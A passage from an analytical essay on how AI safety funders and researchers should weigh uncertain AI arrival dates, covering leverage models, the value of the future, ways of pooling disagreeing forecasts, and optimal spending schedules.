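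*p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is the total resources the problem will have received by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, AI was far less likely to come soon, but an extra unit of work on that case was still about three times as valuable, mostly because many more people would eventually work on the case where AI comes later.

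He then built a second model in which work attracts more work. In this model, a 1% increase in the total work done so far is still a 1% increase when AI arrives, and with logarithmic returns it is worth the same at any date. The value of work on each problem therefore depends on how little work that problem has already received. The median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the earlier one, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

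Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and warned that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion. The answers vary enough to do so. In the first model, the lowest answers to all three questions make work on the later problem about eight times as valuable as work on the early one, while the highest make work on the early problem about 150 times as valuable as work on the later one.

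His "soon" period runs to 2035. A planner who now considers the two periods equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1. Both models would then favour the early problem, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. But the other medians are more than a decade old, so these ratios are little more than a reason to redo the survey.

Neither model includes safety researchers' access to the people who build the system. Many AI safety researchers now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, so a developer is fairly likely to adopt a new technique or at least hear about it. Forethought expects this influence to shrink on longer timelines, as the field becomes more crowded and governments or Chinese developers play a larger role. A Chinese safety community might restore some of the influence, but building one takes years.

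### The case for giving short timelines extra weight

Many people in AI safety think they should favour short timelines by more than the probabilities alone would justify. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Effort does most good where probability times leverage is highest.
- If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its risks, so each of them contributes more.
- AI is more likely to take over if it arrives soon, so there is more risk to remove.
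- People can aim their work better at an early arrival, because the companies, methods and political leaders will be much like today's.
- So short timelines deserve more weight than their probability.

The claim about neglect is convincing for labour, because nobody can save an hour of research time for 2040, but money can be saved. If a fund and the field it supports both grow tenfold before AI arrives, under logarithmic returns the fund buys as much risk reduction as it would have at the start. Neglect therefore gives a funder a reason to prioritise short timelines only if she expects other people's spending to grow faster than her own money.

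There are decent reasons to expect takeover risk to be higher if AI arrives soon. McAleese guessed that superhuman AI built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. On those figures, which he calls very uncertain, the risk would be about eight points lower if superhuman AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027. Fast progress after AI arrives would also give people less time to use weaker, trusted systems to monitor stronger ones. However, Forethought notes that today's methods may be unusually safe, because current models learn a lot about human values from human text, and an early arrival would probably involve those methods.

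But a higher risk is not always easier to reduce. Suppose a project lowers the log-odds of takeover by 0.1. It removes about 2.5 percentage points of risk if the risk is 50%, about 0.9 if it is 90%, and only about 0.1 if it is 99%. The project's effect is therefore largest when the risk is about 50%. Delaney concludes that someone who is very pessimistic in general might do better to invest in long timelines, where success is more likely.

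The claim about aim is the nearsightedness argument turned around. It is probably right, though Cotton-Barratt's respondents put the effect at a factor of only 1.5. Delaney adds that someone who prepares for an early arrival has time to change plans if it comes late, but someone who prepares for a late arrival may not if it comes early. He makes an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end.

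Delaney leans towards acting on a 30th-percentile timeline, the date by which arrival is 30% likely, but acknowledges that in theory people should weigh every date by its probability. The 30th percentile is 1.8 years away for the fast forecaster and about 12 years away for the slow one. Twelve years is still well beyond the near-term project's eight-year limit, so the slow forecaster would keep funding the long-term project.

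### What the future is worth if nobody loses control

Forethought accepts that short timelines are more neglected and carry more takeover risk. Its objection is that preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows, and that this value also depends on the arrival date. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, another version of the same note, gives a formula for the gain from an action on a particular timeline:

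ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

P is the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and K is the value of the future if there is none, on a scale where a takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. The subscript *b* marks the baseline and *x* the outcome with the action. The first term is "takeover impact", the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the baseline value of a future without a takeover. The second is "trajectory impact", the improvement in that value multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover.

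If an action raises P from 0.80 to 0.81 and K from 0.27 to 0.28, its takeover impact is 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.0027, and its trajectory impact is 0.81 × 0.01, or 0.0081. The trajectory impact is three times as large, even though P and K rise by the same amount. Reducing takeover risk is worth most when the future would otherwise be good, and improving the future is worth most when takeover is unlikely.

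MacAskill and Taylor apply this to three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assume that the chance of a near-best future is what matters. They estimate that chance, given no takeover, by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the ones above it in the table. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

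| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can trade with people who hold other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
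| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's reasoning about the concentration of power shows why the middle date comes out best. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a lead decisive enough to dominate other countries, and a 22% chance of a coup if it has one. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, and about a 50% chance that extreme concentration of power follows if it has one. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, with roughly four-fifths of it from the United States. For 2045, she expects slower progress and better preparation to cut the American coup risk to 7%, but she raises China's chance of a decisive lead to 50%.

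Taylor estimates that the future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. Compared with the 2045 timeline, the future on the 2035 timeline is worth 93% more by Taylor's estimates and 58% more by MacAskill's. To justify aiming at 2027 rather than 2035, a person working on takeover risk would therefore have to remove 1.29 to 1.54 percentage points of risk on the 2027 timeline for each point she could remove on the 2035 one.

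Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would meet this condition, and advises them to focus on short timelines. It advises funders to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035, because it doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects before the end of 2027, and because a slower transition might let funders buy large amounts of research from AI systems that people still control. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models the separate problem of how quickly to spend. For people trying to improve the future if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on 2045, because takeover is least likely with that arrival date and the scope for improvement is not clearly smaller.

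### How far to trust the estimates

Forethought presents these numbers as a rough calculation, and Taylor labels three of her four sets of inputs "illegible guesses". According to the note, a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future the most valuable. Before doing the calculation, MacAskill and Taylor had expected futures with longer timelines to be more valuable. They consider the idea of counting the future's value more important than the figures.

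Taylor's published figure of 0.14 for 2045 also seems to be a mistake, because her probabilities for that year multiply to 0.157. Using 0.157 would reduce her 93% advantage for 2035 over 2045 to 75%. Multiplying all the inputs without rounding gives 2035 an advantage of 31–56% over 2027 and 62–75% over 2045, and leaves the order of the dates unchanged.

The more serious weakness is that the 2035 future's advantage over 2027 depends heavily on the rows on values and reflection, which are the hardest to support with evidence. Without them, the 2035 future is worth only 4–6% more. MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about the reflection row. If Taylor lowered her estimate for reflection in 2035 from 55% to 42%, the advantage she finds for that date would disappear.

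Readers may also reject the assumption that nearly all the value lies in near-best futures. Someone who thinks all futures without a takeover are about equally good would use the same K for every timeline, and the usual argument for short timelines would still hold.

Even at face value, Forethought's correction is modest next to some estimates of leverage. *Timelines to what?* (2026), a post on the blog of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, multiplies the importance of the period before 2029 by three relative to 2029–2036, because work in the earlier period is more neglected and easier to aim. If that multiplier leaves out the value of the future, dividing it by 1.29 to 1.54 still leaves a factor of about two in favour of the earlier period. The multiplier comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post says it is quite possibly wrong. But disagreement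 about neglect and tractability probably matters more to the ranking than Forethought's correction does.

### Counting leverage once

Forethought deliberately leaves out how likely each scenario is, so a funder has to combine its advice with her own probabilities. If she accepts that her money would do 54% more good on a 2035 timeline than on a 2027 one, but thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely, she should aim at 2027, because 1.54 × 1 is less than 1 × 2.

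The opposite mistake is to count leverage twice. *Timelines to what?* starts from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which is later than his forecast of when AI research will be automated. It multiplies each period's share by a leverage factor and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The last column shows the result of applying the same factors again.

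| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage factor | Share after weighting | Share after weighting twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 73% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 14% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 11% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 2% |

A single weighting can change a decision. The post considers someone who could take a policy master's degree in 2027 and 2028, which would make her 40% more effective until 2036. On the unweighted shares, the degree is worth 63 (1.4 × 45), compared with 60 for starting work immediately. After weighting, the degree is worth about 61 and starting immediately about 87, so she should skip the degree.

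The weighted column looks like a timeline, so it is easy to count the same consideration twice. Someone who hears "44% before 2029" may take it for a forecast, remember that short timelines are neglected, and raise the figure again. A planner who adopts Delaney's 30th-percentile date and then gives early arrival extra weight can make the same mistake, since Delaney chose that percentile partly because short timelines are neglected. Higher takeover risk can also be counted twice, once as a reason early decisions matter more and again as a reason early work has more leverage.

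In the two-forecaster example, this mistake can reverse the slow forecaster's choice. Suppose she raises the near-term project's value in years 1 to 8 from 2 to 6 because she thinks safeguards for an early arrival are neglected. Its expected value rises from 0.37 to 1.10, still well below the long-term project's 2.36. If she then also triples the weight of those years for the same reason, the near-term project appears to be worth 3.31, and she wrongly funds it over the long-term project.

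## Disagreement as risk: one pooled distribution

A planner who doesn't fully trust either forecaster can combine their forecasts into one distribution and treat it as her own. She then faces an ordinary risk and funds whichever project has the higher expected value. But she needs a reason to give weight to both forecasters and a rule for combining their forecasts.

### Ord's argument for a broad distribution

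In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that lasting disagreement about timelines should lead people to adopt a broad distribution. Very smart and well-informed people still disagree after years of updating on the same news. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates has to believe that people outside it are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does. But if they are her peers, they see things more clearly about half the time. They also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge, so she can't easily show that hers are better. She should therefore spread her probability over all the dates that informed people find credible.

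Ord adds that many forecasters are very unsure themselves. In 2023 the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the leading estimates of when transformative AI would arrive, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. A planner who deferred completely to any one of those sources would still have had a broad distribution. Ord's own 80% interval, from 3 to 100 years away, is also broad.

He also thinks a planner could reasonably mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who disagreed about when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. By the time he wrote, Kokotajlo had moved his dates later and Erdil had moved his earlier. We would expect this if each had started out slightly overconfident, but two forecasters moving towards each other is weak evidence of that.

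Under a broad distribution, slow projects keep a fairly large share of their expected value. Ord's five-year book loses only about a fifth, so it is still the best choice if, ignoring that loss, it would be at least 1.25 times as good as something that has its effect immediately. A planner who put 50% on each forecaster in the two-forecaster example would assign a 39% chance to AI within five years, and would need the book to be 1.6 times as good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for this risk, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

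Ord warns that a wide range of possible dates does not justify picking a convenient one. A minister who hears that experts disagree may plan for AI to arrive late, because that requires the least work from him. Ord compares him to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

### Whether peers deserve equal weight

Ord's remark about peers being right half the time is close to what philosophers call the equal weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen have defended. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Apart from the disagreement, neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake. So each should be about as confident in the other's answer as in her own.

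Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started from. If one friend added correctly, the figures on the bill support her answer, and she discards that support by giving the other answer equal weight. The view also seems to let two people who have both misread the evidence reach a reasonable opinion by averaging their mistaken ones. Philosophers use the term "steadfast" for the view that a person may sometimes keep her opinion when a peer disagrees.

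The restaurant bill is an unusually simple case. Elga accepts that in messier disputes people disagree about so many connected questions that they may not count each other as peers. Disagreement about AI timelines looks a lot like that. The fast forecaster probably thinks the slow one is also wrong about bottlenecks, about how far to extend METR's graph and about how much AI already speeds up research. Each can treat these further disagreements as evidence that the other is a worse judge of the subject.

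A funder with no forecast of her own is in a different position, because she isn't one of the peers. Kelly's argument tells her to examine the evidence. But if she does so and can't tell whether feedback or bottlenecks will dominate, the forecasts themselves are most of what she has to go on, and roughly equal weights seem a sensible place to start. (She could also say that she has no reason to favour either forecaster and still decline to put 50% on each. In that case she is treating the disagreement as ambiguity.)

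### Three ways to combine two forecasts

Equal weights don't settle the pooled forecast, because there are several ways to take an average. Three are common:

- **Averaging probabilities**, or linear pooling, takes the average of the chances that the forecasters give to each date: f(t) = ½f₁(t) + ½f₂(t), where f₁ and f₂ are their probability densities.
- **Geometric averaging**, or logarithmic pooling, multiplies the two densities, takes the square root and rescales the result so that the total probability is one: f(t) ∝ √(f₁(t) × f₂(t)).
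- **Averaging quantiles** takes the average of the dates that the forecasters give for the same percentile. The pooled median is halfway between their medians, the pooled 90% date is halfway between their 90% dates, and so on.

Here are the results for the two-forecaster example, with equal weights.

| | Averaging probabilities | Geometric averaging | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 7.8 years | 6.0 years | 13.3 years |
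| 80% interval | 0.9 to 54 years | 0.9 to 20 years | 2.0 to 44 years |
| Chance of arrival before year 1 | 11% | 11% | 5% |
| Chance of arrival between years 1 and 8 | 40% | 49% | 29% |
| Chance of arrival after year 8 | 49% | 40% | 66% |
| Expected value of near-term project | **0.80** | **0.99** | **0.58** |
| Expected value of long-term project | **1.48** | **1.20** | **1.98** |

The long-term project is better than the near-term project under all three averages. It is more than three times as good under the quantile average, but only about 20% better under the geometric average.

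When both hazard rates are constant, geometric averaging amounts to averaging the rates, which gives (0.20 + 0.03)/2, or 0.115 a year. The fast forecaster dominates this average because their rate is much larger. Averaging quantiles amounts to averaging the mean waiting times, which gives (5 + 33.3)/2, or 19.2 years. The slow forecaster's longer waiting time dominates this average. Averaging probabilities favours neither forecaster, because each project's pooled value is the average of the values the two forecasters give it.

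The pooling methods differ most clearly in the tail. The fast forecaster puts the chance that AI takes more than 40 years at 0.03%, and the slow forecaster puts it at 30%. Averaging probabilities gives 15% and averaging quantiles gives 12%, but geometric averaging gives only 1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that geometric averaging, also called logarithmic pooling, gives weight to experts' low probabilities. An outcome that one expert considers almost impossible therefore gets a low pooled probability, even if another expert considers it fairly likely.

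That makes sense if the expert who rules it out knows something. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence, and very confident forecasts often come from people who have more evidence. It makes less sense if the planner has no idea whom to believe. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put an event's chance at 10% and 1%. Geometric averaging of the odds gives about 3.2%, and averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. The post argues for averaging the probabilities if you don't know which expert to trust. This seems right for a planner who thinks one of the two forecasts is correct and puts 50% on each, because her probability of the event is then half of 10% plus half of 1%.

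The other two rules also depend on details that shouldn't matter. When we average probabilities, the pooled chance of an event depends only on the chances that the forecasters give to that event, a property that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* calls eventwise independence. Geometric averaging lacks this property. If the forecasters had stated only their chances for the three periods in the table, instead of a full curve, the projects' values under geometric averaging would have been 0.83 and 1.48, almost the same as under averaging probabilities. Averaging quantiles gives results that depend on the scale used for waiting times. If we average the logarithms of the waiting times instead of the times themselves, the projects' values change from 0.58 and 1.98 to 0.77 and 1.61.

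Ord's conclusion also depends on the pooling rule. A geometric average can be narrower than one of the forecasts it combines. Here, its 80% interval is about 19 years, compared with 73 years for the slow forecaster. Ord recommends a mixture, which averages the probabilities and keeps the spread.

### Evidence about accuracy

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared pooling rules on 49 studies in which 530 experts estimated quantities from their own fields. The studies included 580 test questions with known answers. For each study, Cooke tested whether the pooled percentiles fitted those answers, and rejected a pool if a fit that poor would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. He rejected the average of quantiles in 28 studies, including 15 at the 0.1% level, and the average of probabilities in only two.

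The quantile averages failed because they were too narrow. Cooke proves that the variance of a quantile average is never more than the average of the experts' own variances, while the variance of a probability average is never less. In the two-forecaster example, the variance is 367 for the quantile average and 769 for the probability average, and the forecasters' own variances average 568. Averaging quantiles also takes no account of how far apart the experts are. If the slow forecaster made all her dates 50 years later, the quantile average would shift by 25 years but become no wider.

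Cooke thinks quantile averaging is suitable for a different task, interpolation. If experts have estimated how far a pollutant spreads sideways at 10 km and at 20 km downwind, averaging the quantiles gives a reasonable distribution for 15 km. The two AI forecasts are rival answers to the same question, so there is no intermediate case to estimate.

Other studies favour averaging quantiles. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* points out that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average is always sharper. Its results for professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation supported quantile averaging, according to Taylor and Meng (2023) in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*. Studies of electricity prices disagree about which method is better, and for wave heights the two do about equally well. Taylor and Meng conclude that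 the choice should be made empirically for each application. They propose a compromise between the two methods, with a setting that forecasters can tune to past data.

There is less evidence on geometric averaging. Cooke defines it but does not test it. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases.

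Whether the pooled distribution is too wide depends on how well calibrated the individual forecasters are. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the things she calls 20% likely happen 20% of the time. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasters produces an underconfident forecast, and more so the more they disagree. But if the forecasters are individually overconfident, the extra width corrects for it. Only 26% of the individual experts in Cooke's database passed his calibration test.

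AI forecasters seem closer to Cooke's experts than to calibrated ones. Todd found that most groups had underestimated recent progress, and the AI Futures Project's team gave less than a 4% chance to what METR then reported. Forecasters also get little practice, because transformative AI has not yet arrived and they cannot check their predicted dates. So averaging probabilities looks like the best default for timelines, although none of these studies tested the rules on a one-off event that may be decades away.

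Averaging probabilities also has a modest guarantee. Krüger shows that, under a broad family of scoring rules, the pool beats the average of its members' scores by an amount equal to their disagreement. For example, forecasts of whether AI arrives after year 8 can be scored by their squared distance from the truth, where lower is better. If AI does arrive after year 8, the fast forecaster scores 0.64 and the slow one 0.05, an average of 0.34, while the pool scores 0.26. The pool beats the average by the same margin if AI arrives sooner. It doesn't beat the better forecaster in either case, but the planner doesn't know which one that is.

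### How much credence the fast forecaster needs

A planner who averages probabilities doesn't have to use equal weights. If her credence in the fast forecaster is *w*, the near-term project is worth 1.23*w* + 0.37(1 − *w*) and the long-term project is worth 0.61*w* + 2.36(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is 0.76, so she should fund the long-term project unless her credence in the fast forecaster is higher than that.

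The threshold is far above 50% because choosing the wrong project loses 1.99 if the slow forecaster is right, about 3.2 times the 0.63 it loses if the fast forecaster is right. The planner therefore needs odds of about 3.2 to 1 in favour of the fast forecaster before she switches. She may think AI will probably come soon and still be right to fund the project that is useful only if AI comes later.

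The threshold is 59% with geometric averaging and 91% with quantile averaging. A planner whose credence is below 59% or above 91% doesn't need to choose between the pooling rules, because all three lead to the same project.

### Why a planner may split the money anyway

With constant returns, the planner still puts everything into one project. But real projects usually have diminishing returns, because the first researchers hired tend to take the most promising questions.

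Suppose that each project's payoff scales with the square root of its funding, so that a quarter of the money buys half the value. If the near-term project gets a share *x*, the pooled value is

V = 0.80√*x* + 1.48√(1 − *x*).

The planner does best when moving a little money between the two projects would make no difference. This happens when the shares are in proportion to the squares of 0.80 and 1.48, so 23% goes to the near-term project and 77% to the long-term one. This split is worth 1.69, compared with 1.48 for putting everything into the long-term project.

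Hedging doesn't require disagreement. With the same square-root returns, the fast forecaster would put 81% into the near-term project and 19% into the long-term one, even if she had never heard of the slow forecaster. The slow forecaster's split would be 2% and 98%. Each maximises expected value under a single distribution.

So funding work on both short and long timelines doesn't show that a foundation is averse to ambiguity. To tell, an observer would need to know how quickly the foundation thinks returns diminish. If the payoff scaled with funding to the power of 0.9, which is close to constant returns, a planner with equal weights would give the long-term project 99.8% of the money. With the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed, the same planner would give it 65%.

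Diminishing returns also explain why a small donor should often give all her money to one project, even if she wants the whole field to split its money. If the field splits its money evenly but should put 77% into the long-term project and 23% into the other, her next dollar does almost twice as much good in the long-term project. She should give all her money to that project, because she is filling a gap in a much larger portfolio. Ord likewise sees individual careers as contributions to humanity's portfolio. He recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more against AI arriving early. But he thinks that people who already work on making AI go well hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it.

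### Where the weights come from

Critics of pooling can fairly say that the weights are arbitrary. When Epoch AI combined five models of AI timelines, it asked its own staff how far they trusted each one. One staff member put 83% on Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates how much computation AI will need by comparison with the brain and evolution. Cotra had found a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Another put 42% on that model and 50% on one that gave an 11% chance by the same date, based on little more than how long researchers had been trying to build it. Averaging all five models' probabilities gives about a 41% chance by 2050 with the first person's weights and 26% with the second's.

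Epoch AI warned that its pooled dates were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method. One model had a median later than the year 3000. It received only 3% of the weight, but it alone would have added at least 29 years to the pooled waiting time if Epoch AI had averaged the medians.

A planner rarely needs precise weights, though. With constant returns, she needs to know only whether her credence in the fast forecaster is above or below 76%. With square-root returns, the best share for the long-term project falls from 92% to 51% as her credence in the fast forecaster rises from 25% to 75%. But if she uses equal weights when either of those credences would have been better, she loses less than 4% of the expected value she could have had. She can lose much more if her weights are badly wrong and returns are nearly constant.

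She can also try to set her weights using data. Pools that weighted experts by how well they did on the test questions had the best combined score for accuracy and informativeness in 40 of Cooke's 49 studies. That overstates the benefit, because the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to score the pools. For AI, only short-term forecasts, like those in Todd's comparison, can be scored so far.

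Pooling can also double-count evidence, because forecasters share sources. Suppose three people read the fast forecaster's work and adopt her view. A poll of all five would then put 80% on the fast forecast, above the threshold, and the planner would switch to the near-term project without any new evidence. Epoch AI's review contains milder cases. Its judgement-based forecasts include both Metaculus and Samotsvety, whose forecasters were chosen partly for their results on Metaculus. They also include a personal forecast by Cotra, which she derived from her biological anchors model, and one by Holden Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models in the review. Epoch AI reduced the double counting by pooling models and personal judgements separately.

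The natural remedy is to weight independent lines of reasoning rather than people. The fast forecaster and her three followers would then share one vote. It isn't always clear who counts as a follower, since someone who checked the argument carefully and found it sound has added some evidence for it. But a planner can at least ask forecasters what they believed before they heard from each other.

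Shared sources are a reason to average forecasts. If two experts start at even odds and each finds separate evidence that makes an event twice as likely as not, someone with both pieces of evidence should put the odds at 4 to 1. Any average of the two experts' odds is still 2 to 1, which is too cautious. If both experts found the same piece of evidence, 2 to 1 is correct. So averaging works best for forecasters who have read the same papers, provided the planner doesn't also treat them as independent sources when she sets the weights.

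### What a single curve leaves out

A curve over arrival dates doesn't show what else will be true when AI arrives. The world would be much like today's if AI arrived early, but might not be if it arrived late. Ord suggests that by 2035 a bubble may have burst and removed today's leading companies, and US export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry. China may have invaded Taiwan, unemployment may have reached double digits, and policies unthinkable now may have become popular. People who warned about AI risk may also have lost influence after years in which nothing dramatic happened.

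These differences affect what a planner should fund. Ord thinks people who take longer timelines seriously should be more open to approaches that wouldn't work in today's world, and less keen on ones designed around its details. A planner who pools the dates but judges every project against present conditions will overlook this.

She can avoid the problem by pooling whole scenarios instead of dates. If W stands for the state of the world when AI arrives, a project's expected value is

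V = Σ P(T = t) × P(W = w | T = t) × L(t, w),

where the sum runs over every combination of date and world. This is a joint distribution, and a planner who accepts it is still dealing with risk. Forethought's estimates of how the value of the future varies with the arrival date are one attempt to supply some of the numbers.

Suppose that the long-term project is worth 4 if governments are willing to regulate AI strictly by the time it arrives and 2 if they aren't, and that they are willing in about half of all cases. A planner who ignores any link between this willingness and the arrival date will value the project at 3 after year 8, as before, and at 1.48 overall. But public concern may take years to build, so governments may be more willing if AI arrives later. If they are willing in 80% of the cases where AI arrives after year 8 and in only 20% of the others, they are still willing in about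 half of all cases, but the project is now worth 3.6 after year 8 and 1.78 overall. Including the link raises the project's overall value by 20% without changing the planner's distribution over dates.

The planner should also record which forecaster each part of the pool came from. As years pass without AI, she should move weight from the fast forecaster to the slow one, so her hazard rate falls even though each forecaster's stays constant. The forecasters may disagree about more than dates. Someone who expects AI soon because automated research will speed itself up probably also expects a sudden transition, while someone who expects it late because of bottlenecks probably expects a gradual one. If the planner averages the dates and speeds separately, she will put a lot of weight on early but gradual transitions, which neither forecaster thinks likely.

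A joint distribution requires more numbers than forecasters usually publish. Even with three periods and two kinds of world, the planner needs six probabilities, plus six values for each project, and she will have to judge most of the probabilities herself. She can keep the task manageable by including only the features of the world that would change which project she funds.

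## When to spend, and what better forecasts are worth

So far the planner has committed all her money at once. A real foundation can keep most of its money invested, spend a share each year and adjust its plans as new information arrives. Saved money earns a return, and the foundation may know more about when AI will arrive by the time it spends. But AI may arrive before the foundation has spent the money.

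Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer quantify this trade-off in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). The funder in their model treats the timeline as risk and looks for the spending schedule that makes AI most likely to go well.

### Money, research and influence

In the model, a single funder controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. Each year she spends some on research and some on influence, and saves the rest. Research includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models. Influence is control over how developers build AI, whether through personal contacts or through legislation. Three equations describe how the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change each year:

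- M′ = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I
- R′ = x_R^η_R × R^α_R − λ_R × R
- I′ = c(t) × x_I^η_I × I^α_I − λ_I × I

Here r is the return on savings, and x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on research and influence. The exponents η are below one, so returns diminish within each year. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, which means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research or 15% more new influence. This is why the funder can't leave all the spending until the end. Ignoring interest and decay, spending $100 million a year on research for ten years produces five times as much research as spending $1 billion in one year.

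The exponents α determine whether work gets cheaper or more expensive as the stock grows. A field that has to work in sequence, for example, would have a negative α_R. The λs are rates of loss. Influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, while research loses only 3% a year. Influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, which c(t) captures. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much.

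Research and influence combine into "preparedness":

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If it is very negative, the scarcer of the two limits preparedness. Cook and Corlouer choose 0.3, because they think the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing developers.

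The chance that AI goes well, if it arrives at time t, is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

(The appendix omits the reciprocal, and without it the probabilities would be greater than one. A simplified version elsewhere in the same text includes it.) One more unit of preparedness raises Q by about l × Q × (1 − Q). This gain is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and very small when either is almost certain.

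The funder then maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is her timeline. This is the familiar sum of probability times value over arrival dates, except that the value at each date now depends on everything she has spent up to then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Cook and Corlouer solve the equations numerically and warn that their method doesn't always find the best schedule.

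### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer solve the model for three timelines and three levels of difficulty. The table gives the average share of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The percentages in the first column are the chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
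| Medium (10%) | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard (4%) | about 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row has ranges because the text gives different figures for the same case. For a hard problem and a 2050 median, it gives about 5%, around 6.5% and 9%. The 2050 rate could therefore be above or below the 2040 rate, but both are far below 35%.

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AI is coming soon and the slowest if it is not. This is because a funder with a 4% chance of success is on the flat part of the S-curve, where another unit of preparedness adds only about a twentieth as much to the chance of success as it would on the easy problem. If AI is likely to come by 2030, she has to start building preparedness immediately to move towards the steep part. With a 2050 median, she can let her money grow and do this later.

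At the time, funders were spending at most about 3% of their capital a year on AI risk. Compared with spending 4% a year forever, the best schedule raises U by 39% for a medium problem with a 2030 median, by 15% with a 2040 median, and by less than 2% for a hard problem with a 2050 median. (Elsewhere the text gives the 15% figure as about 30%.) In the model, ten times as much starting money roughly doubles U, and 50% more money raises it by 22%, so a 15% gain from better timing is worth about as much as a third more money.

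The funder might also bet against her own timeline. She may expect AI soon but consider success hopeless in that case, and so save for a late arrival. In the model this is only occasionally right, because it requires that the chance of success be very low but rise steeply after a few decades of work, that the discount rate be low, and that influence either stay affordable or not matter much. Conversely, a funder with a 2050 median may do best to spend quickly if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is about to become expensive.

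Each of these schedules assumes that the funder knows the values of about 40 inputs, many of which are guesses. Cook says he thought about each estimate for at least five minutes, and sometimes only that long. He later ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew nearly all the inputs at random from distributions and compared the average results of different schedules. The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and about 6% afterwards.

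These rates are lower than most of those in the table, but they aren't directly comparable, because a fixed rate has to work in every decade and the simulation lets the funder spend some of her savings after a warning that AI is close. Cook thinks the best rates would probably be higher without that option. He used few samples and calls the results preliminary. He also describes the schedules as "robust", but he judges them by their average under one set of distributions, so the funder is still dealing with risk.

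### What has changed since 2022

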